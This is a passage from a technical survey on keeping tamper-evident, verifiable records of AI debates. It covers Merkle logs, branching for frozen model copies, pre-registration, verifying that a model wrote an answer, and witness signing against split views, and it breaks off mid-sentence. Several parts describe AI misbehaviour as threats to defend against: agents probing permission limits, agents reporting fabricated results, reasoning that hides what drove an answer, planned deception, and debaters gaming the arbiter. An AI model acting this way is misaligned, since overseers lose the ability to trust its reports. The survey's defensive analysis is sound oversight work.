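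The paper's reported 3 KB proof (3,100 bytes) covers a single event, chosen at random, from a log of 80 million. A hash chain would need 40 million hashes on average, and the reported total of 800 MB implies 20 bytes per hash. The tree has 27 levels, so a path of such hashes alone would take 540 bytes, less than the prototype's complete proof.

Zhang (2026) repeats the figure loosely in *Right to History*, as though 3 KB were enough for the entire log. Separate proofs for all 80 million events would take about 248 GB. A better way to check every entry is to download the log and recompute its root once, and this also works best for a short debate. Small proofs are useful when one log holds thousands of debates or when a reader is allowed to see only part of it.

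Zhang's own system, PunkGo, keeps a Merkle log of what AI agents do on a personal computer. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof is 448 bytes, or fourteen 32-byte hashes. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. A log takes less work to check with a Merkle tree than with a hash chain, but it is no harder to rewrite.

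The exact tree construction also matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues repeat the last entry's hash when the number of entries isn't a power of two, so a log of three events has the same root as a log of four in which the last event appears twice. Their entries have sequence numbers, so a reader who checks those will notice the extra copy.

### What happens when someone edits turn 4

In a six-turn version of the vacation debate, Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies in turn 4 that expedited service takes two weeks. Alice asks whether that includes postage, and Bob says it does.

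After the debate, the custodian changes "two weeks" to "ten weeks" in turn 4. The table shows which checks still detect the edit as the custodian does more to hide it. Each row includes the steps in the rows above it. The saved head contains the Merkle root of all six turns.

| What the custodian does | Links between turns | Bob's signatures | Alice's signature on turn 5 | Tags with changing keys | Head saved elsewhere after turn 6 |
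|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits turn 4 only | Fail at turn 5 | Fail on turn 4 | Passes | Fail | Fails |
| Recomputes the later links | Pass | Fail on turns 4 and 6 | Fails | Fail | Fails |
| Signs again with Bob's stolen key | Pass | Pass | Fails | Fail | Fails |
| Signs again with Alice's stolen key | Pass | Pass | Passes | Fail | Fails |
| Replaces the tags, having secretly kept A₀ | Pass | Pass | Passes | Pass | Fails |

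In the last row, only the saved head reveals the edit, and it does so because it covers the edited turn. A head saved after turn 3 wouldn't help, because the first three turns are unchanged and the custodian could produce a valid consistency proof.

A mismatch with the head shows that the record changed, but it can't restore the missing words. If Bob kept his own copy of the six turns, he can recompute the saved root and prove that he wrote "two weeks". If nobody kept a copy, the reviewer knows only that this version is wrong.

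### How frozen copies turn the record into a tree

In the example above, Alice questioned Bob himself, who had seen the whole debate. With frozen copies, she can wait and question several copies of Bob from just after turn 4.

The record then has two different orders. One is the order in which the host logged the entries, and the other is what each speaker had seen. This log shows both:

| Entry | Continues from | Content |
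|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Alice answers Alaska |
| 2 | 1 | Bob answers Bali |
| 3 | 2 | Alice objects that the passport will arrive too late |
| 4 | 3 | Bob says expedited service takes two weeks |
| 5 | 4 | Alice says two weeks is still too long |
| 6 | 4 | Alice asks a copy of Bob whether "two weeks" includes postage |
| 7 | 6 | The first copy says yes |
| 8 | 4 | Alice asks a second copy the same question |
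| 9 | 8 | The second copy says no |
| 10 | 5 | Bob replies to entry 5 in the main debate |

The second column shows that the second copy of Bob had seen only entries 1 to 4 and the question in entry 8, so it never saw the first copy's answer. If a reader treats the log as a single conversation, Bob seems to say yes and then contradict himself two lines later.

Frozen copies also complicate the use of signing keys that change over time, because restoring Bob's earlier state could also restore an old key that should have been erased. The host should keep keys outside the frozen state and give each copy a separate key for its branch, so that a copy's answer can't pass as something Bob said in the main debate.

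### One log with links to parent turns

A single Merkle log can store this tree if each entry includes the hash of its parent, the turn it continues from. Bindschaedler and colleagues do something similar when one AI agent delegates work to another. The second agent's entry includes the hash of the event in the first agent's log that led to the request. Their entries also have a counter for the log order and an optional tag for events that happened at the same time.

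The parent hashes make a branch easy to verify. To check the second copy's answer, a reader needs entries 1 to 4, 8 and 9, and an inclusion proof for entry 9 alone. Each entry's hash covers its parent, so that proof also fixes everything the copy is supposed to have seen.

A linear log can represent legitimate branches if each entry has a separate parent field that identifies the previous turn in the conversation. Xing and colleagues argue that linear logs can't represent such branches, which is true if "previous entry" must also mean "previous turn". The log itself never branches, so two incompatible versions of it always indicate a fault.

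A single log also preserves the order of events across branches. A reviewer can see whether Alice questioned the copies before or after she raised an objection. If she quotes only the first copy's "yes", the full log shows that she asked a second one. The parent field doesn't prove that the host gave the copy only those earlier turns, so the frozen state needs its own signed hash.

A reader who receives only an excerpt needs some assurance that no other copies answered. Crosby and Wallach's Merkle aggregation can provide it. Each entry has labels, such as "question about turn 4", and each hash higher in the tree also covers a summary of the labels beneath it. The custodian returns the entries with the requested label, along with the hash and summary for each part of the log it leaves out. The reader checks that none of those summaries contains the label.

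This depends on each entry being labeled correctly when it is added, and the log's designers have to choose the label types at the start. Adding 4-byte labels to 32-byte hashes would make stored hashes and proofs 12.5% larger.

### VCT's branches, conversations and accounts

VCT, the system that Xing and colleagues designed for ordinary chatbot conversations, puts the branches into the data structure itself. Users create such branches when they edit an old prompt or ask for a new response. VCT stores each question and its answer together as a node, with the hash

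node = H(parent ‖ Q ‖ A ‖ model settings ‖ file information ‖ timestamp)

The structure then has three layers:

1. Nodes form a hash chain along each branch. The hash of the newest node is the branch's tail.
2. A Merkle tree combines the tails of all branches into a conversation root.
3. Another Merkle tree combines the conversation roots into an account root, which the user and the server both sign with a timestamp.

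In the vacation example, the main debate and the two copies would produce three tails. Changing any answer would change a tail, the conversation root and the account root. If ten debates run under one account, the signed root covers all ten, but a developer could still hide debates by running them under another account.

Continuing a branch replaces its tail, which changes an existing leaf of the tree. Ordinary consistency proofs assume that old leaves never change, so VCT has the user's device check each update separately.

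The device stores only the last signed account root and a small amount of key and timing data. When the user adds a message, the server proves that the old tail belongs under that root. The device then calculates the new tail and uses it to calculate the new account root. It signs the new root only if the server's root matches.

Starting a branch from an older turn requires more data, because the server also has to link that turn to the end of an existing branch. The proof grows with the number of turns in between.

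Storing questions with their answers suits cross-examination, but VCT records a question only after the server has returned a valid answer. If a copy times out, VCT doesn't record Alice's question. In a debate, the copy's failure to answer may be evidence, so the log should record the question when she asks it.

The formula also joins Q and A without marking where Q ends, the same weakness that can break a commitment. Unless the software records the length of each field, someone could move the "No." at the start of a copy's answer to the end of Alice's question without changing the hash.

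### What VCT costs

Xing and colleagues built a prototype in Python and ran each test 50 times on a laptop-class processor. The largest test account had 100 conversations with 500 question-and-answer pairs.

| Test account | Ordinary update | Merging changes from several devices |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or one conversation, short text | 0.26–0.31 ms | 0.26–0.31 ms |
| 20 conversations, short text | 1.7–1.8 ms | 4.4 ms |
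| 100 conversations, short text | 6.8–7.4 ms | 18.5 ms |
| 20 conversations, about 21 KB per pair | 8.5–9.1 ms | 58.3 ms |

The researchers say the core operations take from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds. That fits most of these results, but merging realistic text took much longer. The times exclude the model's work, network delays and disk access. Even 58 milliseconds would probably be negligible compared with the time a model needs to write a long answer. The prototype also recalculates more than it has to, so a better implementation should be faster.

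The security data took 20,896 bytes in the 20-conversation account, regardless of text length. It added 0.9% to storage with about 21 KB of text per pair, and was roughly three times the size of the text with test messages of about 41 bytes per pair.

Cross-examination falls between these cases. If a question and its answer are limited to 200 characters each, VCT's roughly 200 bytes of security data per pair would increase the size of the text by about half, though the total would still be tiny.

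The prototype detected every attack in the researchers' tests, including altered messages, omitted messages in shared excerpts and invalid signatures. These tests show that the software follows its design, but they can't rule out attacks that the designers didn't consider.

### Deletion and shared excerpts

Users may have a legal right to delete a conversation, but a record that simply disappears looks like tampering. VCT replaces the conversation's root with a new value:

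deleted root = H("DEL_SESSION" ‖ old root ‖ deletion time)

When a user deletes a conversation, the server hides or removes the text, but the account root still shows that the conversation existed and when it was deleted. A debater who kept a full copy can recompute the old root and prove what the conversation contained. Users can delete only whole conversations, so they can't remove just one embarrassing branch this way.

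The user's device must also have the latest account root before it can delete anything, and other devices must accept the deletion before they add messages. Otherwise one device might continue a conversation that another had just removed.

A linear log can allow deletion by storing the text elsewhere and logging only its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this and encrypt the text. The operator has to delete the encrypted text, not just the key, because the operator can always derive the key again from a master secret. As with commitments, each answer needs its own random value so that nobody can identify a short answer by checking guesses against its hash. The operator has to delete that value with the text.

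When a user shares part of a VCT conversation, the system copies the chosen nodes into a new hash chain, and the user and server both sign its end. The recipient can detect any later change to the excerpt, even after the user deletes the original conversation. But the new chain doesn't link to the parts the user left out. Alice could share the first copy's "yes" without the second copy's "no", and the excerpt would still be valid. For a debate, an excerpt should at least keep its parent hashes and state how many copies answered.

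### Choosing between the designs

VCT leaves several problems out of scope. Devices may disagree until they synchronise, and security data accumulates over time. All of a user's devices derive the same signing key from a stored secret and a password. This key stays the same from one entry to the next, and the design has no way to replace or revoke a stolen key.

Xing and colleagues also exclude collusion from their security analysis. This is a serious gap in a debate, because one company may control both the "user" and the "server", in which case both signatures come from the same party.

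VCT's check for split views, in which a server shows different histories to different devices, can also implicate an honest server. As written, the offline check treats any two validly signed account roots that differ as evidence of misconduct. But the root changes after every exchange, so honest roots from Monday and Tuesday would differ too. The devices are supposed to synchronise and pause before they compare roots, but an outside reviewer can't confirm this from the roots alone. With a linear log, the reviewer can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads.

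A single Merkle log with parent hashes therefore seems the better choice for a debate. It can include unanswered questions, preserve the order of events across branches and use ordinary consistency proofs. VCT is better suited to personal chatbot accounts, where people switch between devices and delete old conversations.

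## Entries left out or invented before they reach the log

An append-only log protects an entry only after someone has added it. If Alice questions a copy of Bob and the host never logs her question, every hash and signature in the log will still be valid. They will also be valid if the host makes up Bob's answer and signs it with a key it holds for him. A debate therefore needs rules that expose missing entries and evidence that a particular model produced each answer.

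### Turns that never enter the log

Each speaker should number its own messages and sign each number with its message, so that readers can detect a message the host drops on arrival. If Alice's messages in the log run 1, 2, 4, a reader knows that the third is missing. The log's own entry numbers would show no gap, because the next message would take the dropped message's number. Dropping a speaker's last message leaves no gap in either numbering, so the signed closing entry should state how many messages each speaker sent.

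A gap in the message numbers doesn't show who caused it, since Alice could skip a number to make the host look dishonest. The host should therefore issue a receipt when each message arrives, signing the message's hash and promising to log the message by a deadline. If Alice has a receipt for message 3 and the log still lacks it after the deadline, she can prove that the host broke its promise. Certificate Transparency logs make a similar promise to anyone who submits a website certificate. The host could also refuse to issue a receipt, so the debate should pause until Alice gets one. Otherwise the host could ignore an awkward objection and carry on.

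If the rules forbid quoting unlogged answers, Alice has a reason to log replies that hurt Bob, but not replies that help him. The host should therefore log her question before the copy receives it, and log the answer or a timeout before she sees the result. She then can't choose which answers to record after seeing them.

A dishonest host may also add a missing entry later, once someone asks about it. In VCT, Xing and colleagues' transcript system for chatbot conversations, the user's device rejects updates that the server left out earlier and tries to add afterwards. A debate log could instead accept late entries but mark them as late, because some will come from honest hosts recovering from a crash.

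Refused requests also belong in the log, because a reviewer would want to know if Bob tried to open Alice's private notes and the system stopped him. PunkGo, Zhang's log of agent actions, leaves them out. In one test, agents attempted 20 actions. PunkGo refused five because they exceeded the agents' permissions, and it logged only the other 15.

Zhang argues that agents can't keep probing for weaknesses because each attempt uses part of a limited budget. But in the procedure the paper describes, PunkGo checks permissions before it calculates or reserves the amount an attempt will use, so attempts refused at that check appear to use none of the budget. Zhang mentions logging refusals as a possible extension, and a debate should adopt it.

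### Debates that nobody reports

Medical researchers have long had trouble with trials that go unpublished because the results disappoint. Public registers help by listing trials before they begin. A developer could register a debate in the same way by logging an entry with:

- the question, the rules, and hashes of the models and their instructions
- the number of runs, and the conditions for stopping early
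- the method for combining the runs into one result
- a deadline for publishing them

Each planned run has a numbered place in the log, which the developer must fill with either a complete debate or a report of what went wrong. Suppose the developer registers ten runs but publishes only seven, and Alaska won six of those. A cautious reader can count the three missing runs as losses for Alaska, which leaves it with six wins out of ten.

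The stopping conditions matter even if the developer publishes every run. Suppose neither answer is better and each run is a fair coin toss. A developer who may stop after any run, up to a limit of ten, can wait until Alaska is ahead and stop there. The chance that Alaska leads at some point is

1 − C(10, 5) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 75%

where C(10, 5) is 252, the number of ways to choose five runs out of ten. About three times in four, the developer could publish a complete and authentic set of debates that favours Alaska for no good reason.

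A developer could also rehearse in private and register only a run that it already knows Alaska will win. To prevent this, the random seed for run *j* should depend on a value that nobody knows at registration:

seedⱼ = H(registration ‖ later public random value ‖ j)

The developer would still learn from rehearsals how often Alaska tends to win, but not which registered runs it will win. The developer could also register many debates under different names and mention only one, so readers need to know who is responsible for each registration.

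The same problem arises within a single turn, where a debater might write 50 versions of a reply and submit the most persuasive. This may be fair if both sides can do it, but the registration should state the number of versions and the log should include a hash of each. If the rules allow only one version, fixing the seed in advance makes it much harder to discard a weak reply and try again, because a reviewer can rerun the model with that seed.

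### What the record should contain

The arbiter sees only part of what shapes a debate. The log should also include the debaters' instructions, tool use and private reasoning, as well as any questioning they didn't quote.

A debater's instructions can change how a reviewer interprets its words. If the host told Bob to concede after two objections, his concession is weak evidence about Bali. When Bob looks up passport times online, the log should contain his request and the page he received. PunkGo's entry for a command contains hashes of its input and output, but somebody also has to keep the input and output.

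Private reasoning is harder to record because some providers withhold it. OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of the raw reasoning since it released its o1 model in 2024, and Anthropic began returning summaries with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Anyone running a debate on such a service can log only the summary and should label it as one.

Even a model's full reasoning may omit what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models may behave differently, but a reviewer can't assume that a reason had no effect just because the model didn't write it down.

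Private notes can still reveal a planned deception, as they did in the games that Shi and colleagues ran. A debate protocol could log a commitment to the notes and open it only for a reviewer. The arbiter probably shouldn't see the notes, since debaters trained to win would learn to write ones that impress the arbiter.

### Evidence that a model wrote the answer

A complete log may still contain an answer that no model wrote. A provider can also be honestly mistaken about which model it is running, or how well that model is running. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to verify model outputs, cites tests of companies that serve the Kimi K2 model. Some matched a reference version by only 61–72% on rough measures of how they called tools. *DiFR* also describes a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and went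 undetected for weeks.

Five kinds of evidence can connect an answer to a model:

| Method | What it can show | How a false answer could still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | The provider linked this answer to this request. | The provider uses another model or adds a hidden prompt. |
| Trusted hardware | A processor loaded software with a known hash. | The hash doesn't cover the weights, or an attacker breaks the hardware's protection. |
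| Notarised web session | A particular web server sent this text. | The server uses another model, or the client and notary collude. |
| Operating-system recording | A program ran and opened certain files. | An administrator changes the record, or the program reports a made-up result. |
| Re-running the model | The model gives this answer, or nearly this answer, from the logged state. | The answer is too short for small differences to show. |

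The simplest option is for the provider to sign its answers. *AEX* (2026) describes an extension for existing model services in which the provider signs a link between a commitment to the request and a commitment to the complete output. If a trusted intermediary rewrites the request or the output, it signs a record of the change. The provider's signature makes it accountable for the answer, which may be enough when it has no interest in who wins the debate. The signature doesn't prove which weights produced the answer or rule out a hidden prompt.

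**Trusted hardware** runs a program in an isolated part of the processor, called an enclave, and signs a hash of the software it loaded. *EigenAI* (2026) protects keys by splitting them among servers, which check the enclave's signed hash before releasing their parts. For a debate, the hash would have to cover the model's weights as well as the software, and the enclave should also sign the full request and answer. Readers still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

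**Notarised web sessions** don't need the provider's cooperation. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a version in which a client and a notary must work together to set up an encrypted connection to a website. Only the client can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them. The client can later reveal selected parts, and anyone can check them against the signed commitment.

Alice could use this to prove that a provider's server really sent Bob's answer. But she could reveal the answer while hiding the instruction that prompted it, so the rules should require her to reveal the whole request. However, *TrustedARI* (2026), which studies services that pass requests between agents and providers, finds that proving an entire query and response would add too much overhead in that setting. In an alternative design, an intermediary relays the encrypted traffic and checks it against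 set rules without reading it. For tool calls, notarised sessions can also prove what the passport office's website showed on a given day.

**Operating-system recording** serves a different purpose in Zhang's *Right to History*, which argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything AI agents do on their own hardware, where no outside provider keeps a log. PunkGo implements this, adding only about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action. Zhang calls it a kernel, which usually means the core of an operating system, but it is an ordinary program that runs on top of one.

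An agent runs commands outside PunkGo and then reports the results. PunkGo checks that each report has the right fields and correctly formatted hashes, but not that the command ran or that the hashes match real files. An agent could therefore report a debate answer that no model wrote, and PunkGo would log it. Zhang acknowledges this limit, which Certificate Transparency shares.

Real operating-system tools can record when a program opens files or starts other programs. They could show that a process read the model's weights just before Bob answered, but they can't easily link such low-level events to a particular agent action. Zhang suggests comparing records of the two in future work. When the model runs on a provider's servers, a recorder on the user's computer can't observe it at all.

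In principle, cryptography could prove, without revealing a committed model, that the model produced an answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of a word) from a 7-billion-parameter model. A 200-character answer in cross-examination has roughly 50 tokens, so its proof would take about 37 hours.

### Why the same model gives different answers

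Re-running the model is the most direct check, but rounding often makes an honest rerun differ slightly, as it can with a frozen copy. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A difference like this can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

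Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of these additions. Bob's answer may therefore depend on how many other people were using the server. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the company Thinking Machines, who identify this varying load as the main reason that model services give inconsistent answers, whatever kind of processor they use.

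How often the answer changes depends on the task and on how strictly one compares the results:

- Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on a large Qwen model, produced 80 different outputs. The model always chose its most likely next word, so deliberate randomness played no part.
- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server running the widely used software SGLang. The answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%.
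- *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that repeated outputs differed as exact text about 1% to 7% of the time, again without deliberate randomness. When another model judged whether they meant the same thing, more than 99% agreed.

A reviewer who demands identical text will therefore accuse some honest hosts. Comparing meanings avoids most false alarms, but it can miss a small edit that matters and relies on another model's judgement.

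### Making reruns match exactly

Software can remove this variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models, have modes designed to do this. In tests by Xin and colleagues, these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Detent reduced this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times by keeping most of the fast calculation methods and fixing only the few values that would otherwise change with the batch. The results stay the same only while those values do, so a debate should log the values with the debater's frozen state.

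*CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that they always have a repeatable shape. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly, then checks it by recalculating it in a fixed way before releasing it. Both make the server do extra work.

The built-in modes may also produce different scores when a reviewer checks an answer than when the model wrote it. A model normally writes one token at a time, but a reviewer can check a finished answer several times faster by feeding in the whole text at once. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the two methods gave exactly the same next-token scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of four configurations of the built-in modes matched in all 384 comparisons, but the fourth matched in only 3. With Gemma 3 4B, the best of the four matched in 192 comparisons and the others in no more than 5.

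These mismatches may not change any words, but they rule out simply checking whether the scores are identical. Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, that matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They supplied machine-checked proofs that its scores don't depend on batching or on how it stores earlier text. The proofs cover a fixed configuration and assume that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's special mode but more slowly than SGLang's. A deterministic engine can repeat the same mistake every time, so a matching rerun doesn't prove that the software runs the model correctly.

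If exact reruns are possible, a reviewer can settle a dispute by checking whether two outputs match. *EigenAI* is built around this idea and claims that every honest rerun with the same parameters gives identical results. This is practical if the debate's developer plans for it from the start, but much less so if the reviewer has different hardware or the original debate used ordinary settings.

### Allowing for honest differences

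Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and measure whether they are suspicious. Many programs choose a token by giving each candidate a score, adding random noise and picking the highest total. If the reviewer knows the seed, the noise is the same, so only rounding should separate the two results. For each position, their method computes

δ = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T·g꜀)

where ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise and T is the temperature. The subscript *v* marks the token the reviewer gets, and *c* the one in the log. If the tokens match, δ is zero.

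Suppose the reviewer's totals are 4.30 for "about" and 4.29 for "around", and the log contains "around". Rounding could plausibly explain the mismatch, since the gap is only 0.01. If the totals are 5.1 for "two" and 2.6 for "ten", and the log contains "ten", rounding almost certainly didn't cause the mismatch.

In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. At a 98% match rate, a 50-token answer would have a 64% chance of containing at least one mismatch, if mismatches are independent. The size of the gaps is therefore more informative than whether the whole answer matches.

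With no more than 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly when a provider had compressed a model's weights to four bits each. It usually needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed, which is what a reviewer would find if the host had secretly resampled Bob's answer. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. One short reply in cross-examination is too little for a reliable test, but ten replies from the same debater might be enough. An invented passage that the model would never have written should be detectable from fewer tokens, though the researchers didn't test that case.

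Rerunning the model can also expose a hidden prompt, which a provider's signature can't. If the host secretly told Bob to concede, a rerun from the logged instructions will probably favour different words. The reviewer needs the model's weights to rerun it, so if a company keeps them private, only the company or someone it trusts can check.

Some methods compare the model's internal activity instead of its words. Karvonen and colleagues developed one that detected four-bit compression from two tokens. But such methods can't show that the model generated the words. A host could write "I concede" itself, feed the text through Bob's model and save the resulting activity. A reviewer who repeats the calculation will find a match, even though Bob never conceded.

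*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) shows how a loose reproducibility standard can defeat its purpose. It lets agents promise full, statistical or no reproducibility, and measures the statistical kind by how many characters match. It requires a score of 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose. Outputs from different providers scored 0.114 on average, so an answer from a different provider could pass the test for prose.

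### Why passing a known test proves little

Proof that a particular model gave an answer doesn't show that the model is reliable. Developers may want to supply evidence of reliability too, for example by proving that a debater seldom contradicts itself. In the audits of secret models that Luck and colleagues examine, the company can also prove later that each answer to a customer came from the model it committed to. But the audit shows little if the company could tailor that model to the test.

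The researchers' main example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy test. The insurer starts with the test cases and their correct answers. For each test case, it adds very slightly different artificial cases, all labeled "deny". It then trains a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes/no questions, until it fits all of this data. The tree gets every test case right and denies almost everything else.

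A proof that the company followed the training procedure doesn't expose this attack, because the company did follow the procedure. Common statistical comparisons between the training and test data don't reliably expose it either, since the company can add extra copies of the test cases until the two sets look alike. In experiments, the attack worked with knowledge of only a small part of the test data.

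Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found that three were vulnerable and another three would be if the test data were public. They recommend a different order, in which the company first commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, and the company then proves how the model performs on them.

The number of cases determines how much the result means. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t* and passes any model whose error on *n* fresh cases is at most *t* + δ. The chance of passing a model whose true error exceeds *t* + 2δ is then at most

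2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and δ = 2%, this is about 0.07%. If *t* is 10%, a model that passes almost certainly has a true error rate of at most 14%. Halving δ to 1% at the same confidence takes 40,000 cases.

A developer who wants to show that a debater rarely makes errors should publish the hash of the debater's weights before anyone draws the test questions. The developer also needs new questions for the next model, because the first test may have revealed the old ones. The guarantee covers only questions drawn the same way as the test questions. In a real debate, an opponent will look for the questions that the model handles worst, so its error rate there could be much higher.

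## Who keeps the record when there is no arbiter

An arbiter who follows a debate live normally ends up with a copy of it. When nobody judges the debate until later, someone else has to keep the record safe until then, and that custodian often has an interest in the result. The choice of custodian determines who can alter, withhold, lose or leak the record.

### Five arrangements

An operator is the organisation that runs a debater. A witness is an outside party that signs log heads. The table covers debates in which the debaters sign every turn. In rows with a host, the host holds both debaters' signing keys. In the other rows, each operator is a separate company with its own key.

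| Arrangement | Who can alter the record unnoticed | Who can withhold it | Who can lose it | Who can leak it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host alone | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| Each operator keeps a copy that the other has countersigned | Both operators together | Both together; either can refuse to show its own copy | Both, if each loses its copy | Either operator |
| Outside custodian with the only copy | Custodian and both operators; the custodian alone can cut off the ending if nobody else kept a head | Custodian | Custodian | Custodian |
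| Host keeps the text; *n* witnesses sign heads and readers require *t* signatures | Host and at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses | Host | Host | Host; witnesses see only hashes |
| Host keeps the text and publishes the head through a timestamp authority or blockchain | Host before publication; afterwards only with the authority's help or by rewriting the blockchain | Host | Host | Host |

Countersigned copies work well when the operators want different results. If Bob's operator changes "two weeks" to "ten weeks", Alice's operator has a copy of the original wording signed by Bob. But the operators may both want to hide something, such as a turn in which either model revealed dangerous information.

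The value of a countersignature depends on who holds the key. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an AI agent's request sign a receipt for what it observed, so that neither the agent nor its operator can forge the record. The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. In a debate, Bob's operator would sign receipts for Alice's turns, and Alice's operator would sign them for Bob's.

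Most of the rival systems Figuera reviews leave the signing key with the operator or with software the operator runs. A buyer who sees "signed receipts" on a product should therefore ask who signs them. Figuera's own design fails if every receiving service colludes with the operator, so it works better with more independent services. A debate between two operators has only one receiver for each turn, so one dishonest partner can defeat the design.

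### Split views

In a split view, the host shows different versions of one log to different readers. In the vacation debate, for example, the host could send the reviewer a transcript in which Bob says "two weeks" and send the traveller one in which he says "ten weeks". The host holds the debaters' keys, so every signature in both versions is valid and neither reader can find a fault in their own copy.

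But the host also had to sign a head for each version. Both heads cover six turns, but their roots differ. Anyone who sees both has proof, without reading the debate, that the host signed conflicting histories. If one head covers four turns and the other six, both may be honest. To check, a reader with all six turns can recompute the root of the first four and compare it with the root in the shorter head, or ask the host for a consistency proof.

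This comparison needs a channel that the host doesn't control. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) makes this point about large public logs, where direct contact between readers is hard to arrange and scales badly. A debate usually has only a few known readers, who can compare 32-byte roots by email. But a reviewer who arrives a year later can't contact a reader whose existence the host has concealed.

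Witnesses solve this by each storing the last head they signed. When the host presents a longer log, the witness requests a consistency proof, checks it, signs the new head and stores it in place of the old one. *tlog cosignature* specifies the format of these signatures, and *Witness* (2025) is a software package for producing them. A witness needs very little storage and never sees the text.

A witness's signature shows only that the witness has seen no conflicting head. Readers therefore need signatures from several witnesses, and the host must not be able to deceive or control all of them.

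*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes another option, in which two logs record each other's signed roots. A monitor downloads everything in log A, computes what A's root should have been at each length, and compares the results with the roots that A deposited in log B. Log B can't forge evidence against A, because A signed those roots. The scheme gives no protection if both logs collude.

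Even an honest host may need witnesses, because an attacker who steals its signing key can show a false log to one chosen reader without the host noticing. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes how an attacker could do this to Certificate Transparency with the keys of one certificate authority and two logs. If readers also required witness signatures, the attacker would have to deceive or corrupt the witnesses as well.

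### How many witnesses are enough

Suppose there are *n* witnesses and a reader accepts a head only if *t* of them have signed it. Two conflicting heads then carry at least 2*t* signatures between them. Since there are only *n* witnesses, at least

2t − n

of them must have signed both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, that is 2 × 4 − 5 = 3.

An honest witness never signs two conflicting records, so the host needs three dishonest witnesses out of five to get both accepted. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) describes a similar system, in which an honest participant that receives a second, conflicting message refuses to sign it and uses it to expose the sender.

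Requiring more signatures makes a split view harder to create, but it also lets fewer witnesses block the log by refusing to sign. If *t* of *n* witnesses must sign, *n* − *t* + 1 refusals are enough to block it.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals that block a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
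| 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 15 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

In a post to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, Möller calculates when a log can resist both attacks. If *f* witnesses are dishonest, blocking fails when *f* is at most *n* − *t*, and a split view fails when *f* is less than 2*t* − *n*. For the largest *f* that cannot block the log, a split view also fails only if *t* is more than two thirds of *n*. The log must therefore require four signatures from five witnesses, or six from eight. It needs at least four witnesses to tolerate one dishonest witness.

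Möller warns that requiring signatures from five of eight witnesses is weaker than it looks. If three witnesses are dishonest, the host can show one version of the record to three of the honest witnesses and a different version to the other two. The dishonest witnesses sign both, so one version has six signatures and the other has five, and readers accept both.

The same rule applies to large groups of witnesses. According to the 2015 proposal for witness cosigning, if more than 3,000 participants check each entry, up to 1,000 of them could collude without being able to create a split view. A debate doesn't need that many witnesses, but its readers must use the same list. If the traveller trusts five witnesses and the reviewer trusts a completely different set, the host can show each set a different version, and every witness can honestly sign the one it sees.

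The arithmetic also assumes that witnesses fail separately, but 15 identical devices may offer little more protection than one. Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring signatures from 8 of 15 witness devices for one log. Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one device could then split the view. He still thought the proposal was a reasonable start, because the easiest attack on the devices was probably through their software updates, which could compromise all of them as easily as one.

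### Who signs last

The operators also need to agree that the debate has ended. Suppose the closing entry needs both signatures, and Alice's operator signs first. Bob's operator can then complete the entry if Bob did well, or withhold its signature and claim that the debate never finished if he did badly. Alice's operator has only its own signature, so it can't complete the entry alone.

Asking for one more receipt doesn't help, because whoever signs last has the same choice. Earlier turns are safer, because when Bob signs turn 6 he also acknowledges turns 1 to 5. Only the end of the debate has no later signature covering it.

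Cryptographers call this problem fair exchange. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, lists three conditions that a fair protocol must meet. First, if both sides follow the rules and want the exchange, each receives what it was promised. Second, the protocol eventually ends for every honest side. Third, if one side cheats, the honest side loses nothing valuable.

In 1980, Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other can't achieve this without a trusted third party. The proof, as Pagnia and colleagues recount it, works by contradiction:

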